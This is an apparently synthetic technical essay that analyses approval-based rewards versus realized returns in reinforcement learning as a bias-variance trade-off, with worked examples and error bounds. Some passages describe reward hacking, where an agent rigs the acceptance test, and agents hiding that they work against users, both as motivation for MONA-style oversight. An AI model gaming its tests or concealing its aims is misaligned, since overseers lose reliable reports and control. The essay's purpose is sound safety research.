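# Approval Rewards and Realized Returns as a Bias-Variance Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning

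## What is being compared when approval is set against outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a computer program, by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score ordinarily comes from what happens after the agent acts, such as a game won or a test passed. A smaller line of work, most of it by researchers who worry about the safety of very capable AI systems, instead uses an overseer's judgment of the action itself, made before anyone knows the outcome. These researchers call the judgment approval, and the overseer can be a person, a model or a group.

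Suppose an agent runs a year-long engineering project and in the second month has to choose a supplier for a critical part. Projects succeed nine times in ten with the northern supplier and six times in ten with the southern one, so the agent chooses the northern supplier. In the eighth month a flood closes that supplier's factory, the part never comes and the project fails. Training on the outcome makes the agent less likely to choose the northern supplier next time, even though that was the right choice. An overseer who read the plan in the second month would have given it a high score, unaffected by the flood, and training on that score would have made the agent more likely to choose the northern supplier.

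The overseer can also be wrong. They may remember a late delivery from years ago and mark the northern supplier down in every project. Floods are rare, so over a hundred projects the outcomes will come to favour the northern supplier. Averaging the overseer's scores over those projects does not remove the effect of the grudge, because it lowers every score.

### States, returns and advantages

At each step $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, and it takes an action $a_t$. Its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes this policy. After each action, the agent receives a reward $r_t$, a single number. In the supplier case, every reward is 0 until the end of the project, when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An episode is one run from beginning to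 end.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=0}^{T-1-t} \gamma^{i}\, r_{t+i}$$

Here $i$ counts the steps since step $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away, which adds only 0.86 to the return when $\gamma = 0.99$. When $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is usually called "myopic". The realized return is the return that the agent actually collected in one particular episode, including the effect of any floods.

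Averaging over all the ways an episode might go gives the value function, which comes in one version for states and one for actions:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a]$$

The superscript matters. A value always belongs to a policy, because how good a position is depends on who plays on from there. The advantage of an action is the amount by which it beats the policy's average in the same state:

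$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

If the agent picks each supplier half the time and there is no discounting, the northern supplier has a value of 0.9, the southern one 0.6, and the state before the choice 0.75. The advantages are then $+0.15$ for the northern supplier and $-0.15$ for the southern one.

Many training methods use the advantage directly. They write the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, call its expected return $J(\theta)$, and climb the slope of $J$:

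$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

This is the policy gradient for the undiscounted case. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more probable. The advantage determines how far to move and whether to move forwards or backwards, so actions that score above average become more likely and the rest less likely.

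The true advantage is unknown, so training uses an estimate, which can come from approval or from outcomes. The simplest estimate from outcomes is the realized return minus the value of the state. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021) describes the subtracted term as a control variate, which reduces noise without changing the average. With a state value of 0.75, a successful project scores $+0.25$ and a failed one $-0.75$. An agent that keeps choosing the northern supplier gets $+0.25$ nine times in ten and $-0.75$ once, in the flood year. These average to $+0.15$, the true advantage.

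### Bias, variance and two kinds of target

Write $q$ for the true value of an action and $\hat q$ for some estimate of it. The bias is the error that remains however many such estimates one averages. The variance is the spread of the estimates around their own mean, and averaging does reduce it. The mean squared error, which is the usual overall measure of how far off an estimate tends to be, splits into the two:

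$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat q - q)^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat q] - q\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat q - \mathbb{E}[\hat q])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

The split works because $\hat q - q$ is the sum of a fixed part and a random part with mean zero, so the cross term in its square averages to zero.

For the northern supplier, the outcome of a single project has no bias and a variance of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. That corresponds to a typical error of 0.3, twice the size of the advantage that training is trying to pick up. Now take an overseer with a mild grudge who scores the northern supplier at 0.8 every time. The bias is $-0.1$, the variance is zero, and the mean squared error is 0.01, nine times smaller than that of a single outcome. But the average of $N$ outcomes has an error of $0.09/N$. After nine projects the two are level, and from then on the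 outcomes are the better guide. (The figures are invented, of course, and a real overseer is also inconsistent from one day to the next, which adds variance on that side as well.)

Reinforcement learning met this choice long before anyone proposed approval, in the problem of learning the value function itself. A learned estimate of the value function, $\hat V$, goes by the name of the critic. To train it one needs a target, a number towards which each update moves the estimate. The Monte Carlo target is simply the realized return up to the end of the episode:

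$$\text{Monte Carlo target} = G_t$$

The temporal-difference target, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, takes one real reward and fills in the rest with the critic's own estimate for the next state:

$$\text{temporal-difference target} = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1})$$

Bootstrapping means using an existing estimate in place of rewards that have not yet arrived. If, after many earlier projects, the critic values the state "contract signed with the northern supplier" at 0.85, then the temporal-difference target for the choice of supplier is 0.85, regardless of the weather six months later. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the standard trade-off, in which the Monte Carlo target is unbiased but has high variance, while the temporal-difference target has low variance but includes any error in the critic's estimate. Intermediate targets use $k$ real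 rewards followed by an estimate, and error bounds exist for them.

Whether Monte Carlo or temporal-difference learning works better in a particular case depends on the size of the bias, the size of the variance and the amount of data. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019) describes a small problem in which several early states all lead through the same later states to a single random reward. Monte Carlo learning estimates each early state's value only from the episodes that passed through it. Temporal-difference learning pools all the episodes at the shared states and passes the result back, which divides the variance by the number of early states. But if the critic cannot represent the right value at a shared state, temporal-difference learning also passes that error back to the early states, while Monte Carlo learning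 largely avoids it.

An overseer's mistakes could spread in much the same way. An overseer with a wrong belief about contracts in general will misjudge every action that leads to a contract.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed training by approval in 2014. In the essay that is now Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he imagines a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasted this with goal-directed agents, which pursue some outcome by whatever means they find. He worried that a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal would work against its users and hide the fact, whereas one that acts on slightly wrong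 ratings would merely act badly. This worry, rather than noise, was his reason for the proposal. A follow-up post, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, shortens the rule to picking the action that the human operator would, on reflection, consider good.

Christiano acknowledged that the weaker judge limits the quality of the decisions, because Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both him and Hugh. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, whether or not they are. In estimation terms this is bias, although the essay does not use the word. Christiano hoped to reduce it by giving Hugh more time, more computing power and a staff of assistants.

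In another of the essay's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh rates whichever action is in fact best 1 and everything else 0, Arthur should drive, because driving has a 99 per cent chance of being best and the ratings don't reflect how bad a collapse would be. Christiano's remedy was for Hugh to judge which action is best *ex ante*, from what could be known beforehand, and to make the ratings reflect the stakes. An overseer who judges the supplier decision in the second month is judging it *ex ante*.

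The definition in current use comes from a group at Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", define approval as the overseer's estimate of how much an action improved future prospects. They credit Christiano with a similar conceptual target, and they name "decoupled approval", a proposal that Uesato and colleagues made in 2020, as close in spirit but dependent on stronger assumptions. Their agent maximizes the immediate reward plus the approval and nothing further:

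$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a)\,\big]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ the approval. The optimization horizon, meaning the number of future steps whose rewards training lets influence an action, is thus as short as it can be. All the foresight has to come from the overseer.

The two versions differ on whether approval may use hindsight. Christiano listed hindsight among the resources Hugh might draw on. Farquhar and colleagues rule it out, requiring that approval not depend on observing what the agent's action led to. They want to avoid reward hacking, in which an agent collects a high reward in a way its designers would not want, for example by tampering with the test that decides whether a project counts as a success. Training on outcomes would reinforce a multi-step plan of that kind, and so would approval given after the outcome is seen. They tested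 this in experiments with language models and a small simulated world.

The realized return is an unbiased sample only of the expected reward as the designers wrote it down. If the agent rigs the acceptance test, the return will be 1, and averaging more returns will not bring the estimate closer to the reward the designers intended.

An overseer who judges an action without seeing its outcome can make different assumptions about who will finish the task. Farquhar and colleagues order the options by how much they depend on outcomes. In the most cautious option, the overseer considers how they themselves would finish the task after the action. In the next, the overseer assumes that the agent will continue but does not see what it does. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases. At the other extreme, the overseer plays everything out in the real environment and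 scores the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The two cautious options estimate different quantities, the first being the action's value under the overseer's policy and the second its value under the agent's. These can differ because an action that works well when an expert follows it up may be a poor choice for an agent that cannot.

### The analogy, and where it may fail

Approval corresponds to the critic's estimate, and the realized return to the Monte Carlo target. Approval and the critic's estimate are both judgments of long-run prospects, so they are mostly unaffected by chance in later events, but they include the judge's errors. If the analogy is close enough, research since 1988 on when to trust a critic, and after how many real steps, should help us understand when to trust an overseer.

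The formulas give some support for this. The temporal-difference error is the temporal-difference target minus the critic's current estimate, or $r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$. Its last two terms measure how much the agent's prospects changed over the step, which nearly matches the wording of the 2025 definition. An overseer who cannot see the next state has to average over the possible ones. If their approval equals $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\hat V(s_{t+1})] - \hat V(s_t)$, the quantity that MONA maximizes has the same average as the temporal-difference error. With a perfect $\hat V$, that average is the advantage. Farquhar and colleagues also cite earlier research in which human feedback often contained foresight and could be modeled by an advantage function.

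But a human overseer can err in ways that have little to do with luck. In its 2016 match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An agent trained on wins and losses could find such a move, but Farquhar and colleagues concede that their method would have great difficulty doing so, because an overseer would not have approved of it.

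The most serious threat to the analogy is that rewards correct a critic's errors over time, while an overseer's errors may persist. Every finished project yields a temporal-difference error that pulls the critic's estimate towards what the agent actually collected, and, as Rawat notes, the bias of the temporal-difference target shrinks as the value estimate improves. A critic that initially values the northern supplier at 0.8 will move towards 0.9, unless its form prevents it from representing that value. People do learn from projects they have watched fail, and a developer can retrain a model that gives approval, but the training procedure requires neither, and the rule against using observed consequences excludes the most direct way to correct an overseer. In the supplier case, if the overseer never changes, outcomes become more accurate than the overseer after nine projects and remain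 so. A critic learns from those same nine projects, so outcomes may take far longer to become more accurate than the critic, if they ever do.

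## Theory of the error in judging a single action

In the supplier case, outcomes became as accurate as the overseer's judgment after nine projects. That figure depended on the variance of a single outcome and the size of the overseer's bias. Both have several sources, and it matters which source dominates.

### Where the variance of a return comes from

Suppose the agent has chosen the northern supplier and the project is finished. The river may have flooded along the way. The agent's policy is usually somewhat random, so it may have picked a careless installer in the fifth month. The inspector at the acceptance test may have failed a sound machine or passed a faulty one. All of these events affect the final number, but none of them is evidence of whether the supplier was a good choice.

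The law of total variance separates these effects. For any two random quantities $X$ and $Y$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid Y)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid Y]\big)$$

The total is the spread that remains once $Y$ is known, plus the spread due to $Y$ itself. Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, applies the law twice at every step of an episode, once to the agent's choice of action and once to the state that follows. Here the first action is fixed, because it is the one under judgment. With an extra term for the inspector, the variance of the measured return $\tilde G_t$ is then

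$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde G_t \mid s_t, a_t) = \underbrace{\sum_{j \ge t} \gamma^{2(j-t)}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r_j + \gamma V^\pi(s_{j+1}) \mid s_j, a_j)\big]}_{\text{chance in the environment}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j > t} \gamma^{2(j-t)}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{a \sim \pi}\, Q^\pi(s_j, a)\big]}_{\text{the agent's later choices}} + \underbrace{\sigma_m^2}_{\text{measurement}}$$

The measurement term assumes that the inspector's mistakes average to zero. If they don't, the excess is a bias.

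Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, split the return of a single episode similarly. They treat the environment's randomness as an imaginary second player's moves and calculate how much each one changed the agent's expected return. If the project had a 95 per cent chance of success before the flood and none after it, the flood contributed $-0.95$. In their example, two people each pick their favourite lottery numbers and one of them wins. Neither choice was better, so the whole difference between their returns is due to luck.

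Longer tasks tend to give noisier returns because the terms add up. If a return is the sum of $n$ independent chance events, each with variance $v$, its variance is $nv$ and its typical error is $\sqrt{nv}$. A hundred events produce ten times the error of one, while the advantage of the first action may be no larger. Discounting limits this growth, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the variance can't exceed about $50v$, however long the episode. The effect on training as a whole can be steeper. According to *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026), the standard upper bound on the variance of one common policy-gradient estimate grows with the cube of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Moving from $\gamma = 0.9$ to $\gamma = 0.99$ therefore raises the bound a thousandfold, though the actual variance may be far below it.

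When the only reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance of the return can never exceed 0.25, so longer episodes make an action harder to judge by shrinking its advantage. Li considers a chain of choices in which a single mistake ruins the episode and the agent gets each choice right with probability $p$. If $P$ is the probability of getting all the later choices right, a correct current choice has an advantage of $(1-p)P$, which shrinks exponentially with the number of later choices. With $p = 0.9$, Li's formula implies that it takes 187 episodes to reduce the typical error of the average return to the size of the advantage when there are ten later choices, and about 2,260 when there are thirty.

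Nothing in this chain depends on chance in the environment. The same is true when a language model reasons in text, since the next state is the text so far plus the next token (a word or part of one). Li shows that in such a deterministic setting all the variance of the return comes from the model's own choices, so a task can have very noisy returns even without random events such as floods.

### What approval removes and what it adds

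An overseer who rates the choice of supplier in the second month hasn't seen the flood, the installer or the inspector, so their rating contains none of the formula's three terms. The temporal-difference target does less well because it includes whatever happened between the action and the next state. Li points out that this part remains even with a perfect critic. A $k$-step target includes the chance events of $k$ steps.

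*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer et al., 2018) shows why this helps with the example of someone who repairs pocket watches for sale and wants to know whether a certain brand is worth repairing. The sale price is known, but the costs of repair and delivery vary. A repairer who knows the average delivery cost can add it to each repair bill and then needs to average only the repair costs. An overseer likewise substitutes an average for everything that comes after the action, but has to guess that average and may be wrong.

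Like floods, the agent's later choices add noise when the question is which supplier to pick, but the variance due to the choice of installer also measures how much that choice matters. Li warns that suppressing such variance everywhere would destroy the learning signal along with the noise. Approval avoids this problem as long as the overseer rates the choice of installer separately when it comes up. The overseer must also consider the later choices this agent would make rather than those an expert would make, or the difference becomes part of the overseer's bias.

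The $i$-th rating of an action can be written as

$$\hat q_i(s,a) = q(s,a) + b(s,a) + \varepsilon_i$$

where $q$ is the action's true value, $b$ is the bias, which is the same in every rating, and $\varepsilon_i$ is rating noise with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. The average of $M$ independent ratings has a mean squared error of $b^2 + \tau^2/M$.

Whether a mistake counts as bias or noise depends on what changes from one rating to the next. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes language-model judges whose verdicts depend on the order in which they read the options. This effect is a bias if the order never changes, but the developer can remove it by varying the order and averaging the verdicts. Using several overseers similarly reduces the effect of personal grudges, but not of a mistaken belief that all of them share.

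### Two actions and two overseers

Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.60 and action B with probability 0.50. (The figures in this example and in the rest of the section are invented unless a source is named, and the arithmetic on them comes from no published work.) The variance of one outcome is $0.60 \times 0.40 = 0.24$ for A and 0.25 for B. After $N$ episodes with each action, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error, or typical distance from the true gap, of $\sqrt{0.49/N}$. The gap of 0.10 is two standard errors wide when

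$$0.10 = 2\sqrt{\frac{0.49}{N}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N = \frac{4 \times 0.49}{0.10^2} = 196$$

It takes about 196 episodes with each action for the gap to reach two standard errors. After 49, the gap is only one standard error, and B, the worse action, will still look better about 16 times in 100.

The number of episodes such comparisons need is generally inversely proportional to the square of the gap. If B succeeded with probability 0.55, the gap would be half as large, and the comparison would take 780 episodes with each action. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (Yang, Tan and Cheung, 2025) gives the same scaling for finding the best of several options with a chosen level of confidence.

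These episodes also have to start from the same state and continue under the same policy. A developer can restart a language model from the same half-finished text hundreds of times, but no one can repeat the second month of a year-long engineering project 196 times, so $N$ may well be 1 in such tasks.

An overseer whose ratings average 0.55 for A and 0.58 for B underrates A by 0.05, overrates B by 0.08, and so prefers the worse action. If the rating noise has a variance of 0.0025, or a standard deviation of 0.05, one rating of each action puts A ahead about a third of the time. Averaging a hundred ratings of each almost never does. More ratings make the result worse here because A comes out ahead only when noise outweighs the overseer's bias.

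A second overseer overrates both actions by 0.08, giving average ratings of 0.68 and 0.58. The errors are no smaller overall, but the 0.10 gap between the actions is exactly right. A single rating of each action ranks them correctly about 92% of the time. Matching that accuracy using outcomes would take 98 episodes with each action.

The difference between these overseers is in how their bias varies across actions. To turn ratings into advantages, one subtracts the policy's average rating in that state. Ignoring noise, this gives

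$$\hat A(s,a) = A^\pi(s,a) + b(s,a) - \bar b(s), \qquad \bar b(s) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\, b(s,a')$$

Any bias that all the actions in a state share cancels when the actions are compared. *RUDDER* relies on this fact, because its estimates of action values are off by an amount that depends only on the state, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the advantages are unaffected. A bias that differs between actions does not cancel, and it reverses the order of A and B when the overseer favours B by more than A's true lead. The first overseer favours B by $0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13$, which is more than A's true lead of 0.10, so it ranks B above A.

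By this standard, the mild grudge in the supplier case was harmless. Even when rated 0.8, the northern supplier ranks higher as long as the overseer rates the southern one near its true value of 0.6. After nine projects, outcomes gave a better estimate of the northern supplier's value, but using them could not have improved the choice of supplier.

### When returns become the better estimate

Sometimes the value itself is needed, for instance to decide whether a project is worth starting at all. Let the variance of a return be $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the rating variance $\tau^2 = 0.0025$ and the bias $b = 0.08$, with one rating and one outcome per episode. After $N$ episodes the mean squared errors are

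$$\text{returns: } \frac{\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \text{approval: } b^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{N}$$

and they are equal when

$$N = \frac{\sigma^2 - \tau^2}{b^2} = \frac{0.2475}{0.0064} \approx 39$$

The crossover depends far more on the bias than on anything else here. Halving the bias would put the crossover at about 155 episodes, and with no bias it would never happen.

There is no need to choose one estimate and discard the other. Put weight $w$ on the average rating and $1-w$ on the average return. If their errors are independent, the mean squared error of the mixture is

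$$w^2\left(b^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{N}\right) + (1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight on approval:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma^2/N}{b^2 + \tau^2/N + \sigma^2/N} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N b^2 + \sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

| Episodes $N$ | Error of returns | Error of approval | Best weight on approval | Error of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0250 | 0.0067 | 0.79 | 0.0053 |
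| 39 | 0.0064 | 0.0065 | 0.50 | 0.0032 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0064 | 0.28 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0064 | 0.04 | 0.00024 |

The mixture helps most around the crossover, where it halves the error of either estimate alone. By a thousand episodes approval contributes almost nothing.

Statisticians know this formula from medicine, where a small randomized trial gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of a treatment's effect and a large set of patient records gives a precise but possibly biased one. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, give the general version, which allows the two errors to be correlated:

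$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_u^2 - \sigma_{bu}}{b^2 + \sigma_u^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2\sigma_{bu}}$$

Here $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances of the unbiased and the biased estimate, and $\sigma_{bu}$ is their covariance. Independence is a reasonable assumption when the overseer rates the action before the outcome is known. It fails when the overseer already knows the outcome, because a lucky success will raise the rating as well as the return. If the ratings move one for one with the luck in the outcome, $\sigma_{bu}$ equals $\sigma_u^2$ and the best weight on the ratings is zero, because they contain all the noise of the outcome plus the overseer's own errors. This is a statistical reason to keep outcomes from the overseer, separate from the worry about reward hacking.

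*Causal Effect Estimation from Observational and Interventional Data* (2023) derives the best single weight for several quantities at once, using the sum of their squared biases. For the choice between A and B, that would give approval too little weight, because it penalizes a bias that both actions share. Applying the formula to the gap between the actions avoids this. For the overseer who overrates both by 0.08, the gap has no bias, and the best weight on approval stays at 0.99 however many episodes there are. The overseer who prefers B also overrates B by 0.08, but the gap is off by 0.13, and the best weight falls from 0.74 at $N = 10$ to 0.22 at $N = 100$ and 0.03 at $N = 1{,}000$.

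### Estimating the bias from outcomes

Computing these weights requires knowing the bias, and if we knew it exactly we could subtract it from the ratings. The obvious estimate of the bias is the average rating minus the average return. The mean of this estimate equals the bias, but its variance is $(\sigma^2 + \tau^2)/N$, slightly more than the variance of the average return. As Oberst and colleagues observe, when the two errors are independent, estimating the bias is at least as hard as estimating the value itself.

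In the example, a bias of 0.08 is two standard errors wide only after

$$N = \frac{4 \times 0.2525}{0.08^2} \approx 158$$

episodes. Returns became the better estimate at 39. For the hundred-odd episodes in between, approval is the worse guide and the data will often not show it.

One could still put the estimated bias into the formula and use the resulting weight. Oberst and colleagues studied this method, using the squared difference between the two estimates in place of $b^2$. A very large bias does little harm, because the difference is obvious and the weight on the biased estimate falls towards zero. In their simulations, the most harm came from intermediate biases, which were large enough to matter but too small to detect reliably. They also proved that if the two errors are independent and their variances are known, the mean squared error is never more than 2.25 times that of the unbiased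 estimate alone, whatever the bias. They cite an old statistical result that no method of combining the two estimates can beat the unbiased one at every level of bias.

*Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* applies a similar check to a critic. It builds a confidence interval for each state's value from Monte Carlo returns. If the temporal-difference target lies inside the interval, the method accepts it, and otherwise it uses the middle of the interval. One could screen an overseer's ratings this way, but the same limit would apply. With 39 episodes, an interval of two standard errors extends 0.16 in each direction, so a rating that is off by 0.08 will usually pass.

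The difficulty gets worse when the agent chooses actions as it learns, because the ratings then influence which outcomes it sees. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, prove this for a learner that starts with possibly biased data and then has to earn as much reward as it can. They compare two situations with identical starting data favouring option 1. Option 1 is in fact better in the first situation, and option 2 is better in the second. A learner that benefits from the data in the first situation does so by rarely trying option 2, so in the second it collects too few outcomes from option 2 to discover its mistake, even if it has unlimited biased data. Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for a learner that only has to identify the best option. Ratings from an overseer fit this setting quite well, since they too are noisy numbers whose average may differ from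 the true value.

Both papers avoid the impossibility by assuming an upper limit $B$ on the size of the bias for each action. If a learner pools $M$ ratings with $N$ outcomes, the bias of the pooled average is at most $BM/(N+M)$, and the learner can widen its margin of error by that amount. Cheung and Lyu's method computes one optimistic estimate from the outcomes alone and another from the pooled data, and uses the lower one. Approval would then help while outcomes are few, and lose its influence once the outcomes determine the value more precisely than $B$ does. The learner does not need to know the exact bias, but $B$ has to come from something other than the outcomes of the action in question.

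Outcomes from other actions are the natural source of more evidence about the overseer's bias. Suppose the overseer has rated 50 actions, each with ten recorded outcomes. The ten outcomes for any one action give almost no information about a bias of 0.08. But if the bias is the same for all 50 actions, the 500 outcomes together estimate it with a standard error of about 0.022, which is precise enough. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* does something similar for model judges, correcting their overconfidence with a two-parameter fit on a small set of labelled examples. The old result about combined estimates is also less of a limitation with pooling, because, as Oberst and colleagues note, it holds for a single quantity. With three or more quantities, some methods always have lower total error than the separate averages, although the error for any particular quantity may not be lower.

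The bias that is easiest to estimate this way matters least. A constant tendency to overrate shows up clearly across 50 actions, but it doesn't affect the choice between them because it raises every rating by the same amount. A dislike of one supplier appears only in that supplier's ratings, so correcting it requires outcomes from that supplier's projects. Other biases fall between these two because they follow a pattern, such as a habit of overrating whatever is cheap. They change decisions, and they can be estimated from other actions if someone looks for the pattern.

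The analysis above treats the average return as the true value, but it is the true value only under the reward as measured. If the acceptance test passes machines that look good but break within a year, the average rating minus the average return estimates the overseer's bias minus the test's bias. An overseer who correctly gives such machines lower ratings will appear biased against them, and correcting those ratings to match the outcomes would add the test's flaw to the approval reward.

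## Theory of estimates that combine real steps with a prediction

One way to combine an overseer's rating with a complete return is to average them. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually add up the real rewards for a number of steps instead, then add a critic's estimate of the rewards after that. With an overseer in place of the critic, a developer might let each engineering project run for three months, add up the rewards so far, and ask the overseer to estimate the rest.

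### The error of a k-step target

The $k$-step target is

$$G_t^{(k)} = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i\, r_{t+i} + \gamma^k \hat V(s_{t+k})$$

With $k = 1$, this is the temporal-difference target. Once $k$ reaches the end of the episode, nothing is left to estimate, and this is the Monte Carlo target.

In the supplier case every reward before the end is zero, so the $k$-step target is the discounted estimate of the project's prospects $k$ steps later. Each step is one month. The agent chooses the supplier in month two, and the flood comes in month eight. With $k = 5$ the estimate dates from month seven, so the flood can't affect it. With $k = 7$ it dates from month nine, after the factory has closed. Each extra step replaces part of the prediction with actual events, some of which are due to luck.

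Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, turned this intuition into a formula. They keep the policy fixed, limit each reward to between $-1$ and $1$, and store a separate value for every state. Learning runs in phases. In each phase the learner collects $N$ fresh episodes from every state, and the new estimate for a state is the average of its $N$ $k$-step targets, which use the estimates from the phase before. If $\Delta_m$ is the largest error at any state after phase $m$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

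$$\Delta_m \le \underbrace{\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3\ln(k/\delta)}{N}}}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{\gamma^k \Delta_{m-1}}_{\text{inherited error}}$$

The sampling error comes from the $k$ real rewards in the target, because the learner replaces the true mean of each with an average over $N$ episodes. The square root is a margin wide enough to cover all $k$ averages at once, so $k$ appears inside the logarithm. The fraction in front is the sum $1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}$, because each reward's error is multiplied by that reward's discount. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the sum is 1 for $k = 1$ and 6.5 for $k = 10$, and it never exceeds 10.

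The inherited error comes from the old estimate, which enters the target only after $k$ steps of discounting. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the new estimate takes over up to 90 per cent of the old error when $k = 1$, but only 35 per cent when $k = 10$. (For the guarantee to hold at every state and in every phase, $\delta$ has to be divided among them, which widens the margin a little.)

### A critic that learns and an overseer that does not

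A learned critic goes through many phases, and each one starts from the error that the last one left. Kearns and Singh apply the formula repeatedly, starting from an error of 1, and get

$$\Delta_m \le \frac{1-\gamma^{km}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3\ln(k/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{km}$$

The initial error shrinks exponentially over successive phases, and faster for larger $k$, but the remaining sampling error is also larger for larger $k$. With the paper's settings of $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $N = 3{,}000$, the bound after one phase is 0.95 for $k = 1$ and 0.79 for $k = 10$. The bound for $k = 10$ never falls below 0.68, while the bound for $k = 1$ approaches 0.48 and is the lower of the two from the tenth phase on.

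It is therefore better to change $k$ during learning. Kearns and Singh propose choosing, in each phase, the $k$ that lowers the bound most. For the same settings, this gives 22 in the first phase, then 7, 4, 3, 2, 2, and 1 from there on. The critic's predictions are uninformative at the start, so the learner should rely on real rewards for as many steps as it can. As the critic improves with each phase, it becomes better to use its prediction after fewer steps. Kearns and Singh also found that a decreasing schedule worked best in a small simulation.

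Some practical systems also lower $k$ during training. *Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent for Atari video games that lowers $k$ from 10 to 3. That agent learns partly from stored episodes, in which an earlier policy chose the actions. The $k$ real rewards are an unbiased sample only if the current policy chose the actions that led to them, so using a large $k$ with old episodes introduces its own bias.

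Now put an overseer in the critic's place. Suppose the overseer misjudges states by up to $\varepsilon$, and nothing in training changes their mind. The inherited error is then the same however long training goes on, and after $N$ episodes the bound is

$$\text{error} \le \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3\ln(k/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^k \varepsilon$$

(This version is a new derivation from Kearns and Singh's formula, and neither it nor the numbers below come from published work.) There are no phases any more, so $N$ counts all the episodes collected so far. More episodes shrink the sampling error and leave the overseer's error alone. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$:

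| Episodes $N$ | Bound at $k=1$ | Bound at $k=10$ | Best $k$ | Bound at best $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 30,000 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 37 | 0.25 |
| 300,000 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 57 | 0.08 |

The learner should ask the overseer after a single step ($k = 1$) while episodes are few, and wait for more steps as episodes accumulate. At $k = 1$, a hundred times more data hardly helps, because the bound can't fall below $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$.

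The bound for $k = 10$ can be lower than the bound for $k = 1$ even when the actual error is higher, because the two bounds may be loose by different amounts. Pan and Schölkopf (2026) point out in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction Using Control Variates* that the bound also leaves out the noise from which states the episodes happen to reach after $k$ steps. Suppose a step gives no reward and leads with equal chance to a state worth 5 or a state worth $-5$, and the estimates for both are exactly right. With 3,000 episodes, the average one-step target is typically off by $0.9 \times 5/\sqrt{3000} \approx 0.08$, but the formula gives a bound of only 0.05. The bound can therefore understate the error when chance determines the next state, and the table above has the same problem. Pan and Schölkopf also note that the bound grows without limit as $k$ increases,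 although the discounted return stays bounded.

One special case allows an exact answer. Suppose the overseer is off by the same $\varepsilon$ in every state, each step adds noise of variance $v$ to the return (counting both its reward and the state it leads to), and episodes are very long. The mean squared error of the average of $N$ targets is then

$$(1-\gamma^{2k})\,\frac{v}{(1-\gamma^2)N} + \gamma^{2k}\varepsilon^2$$

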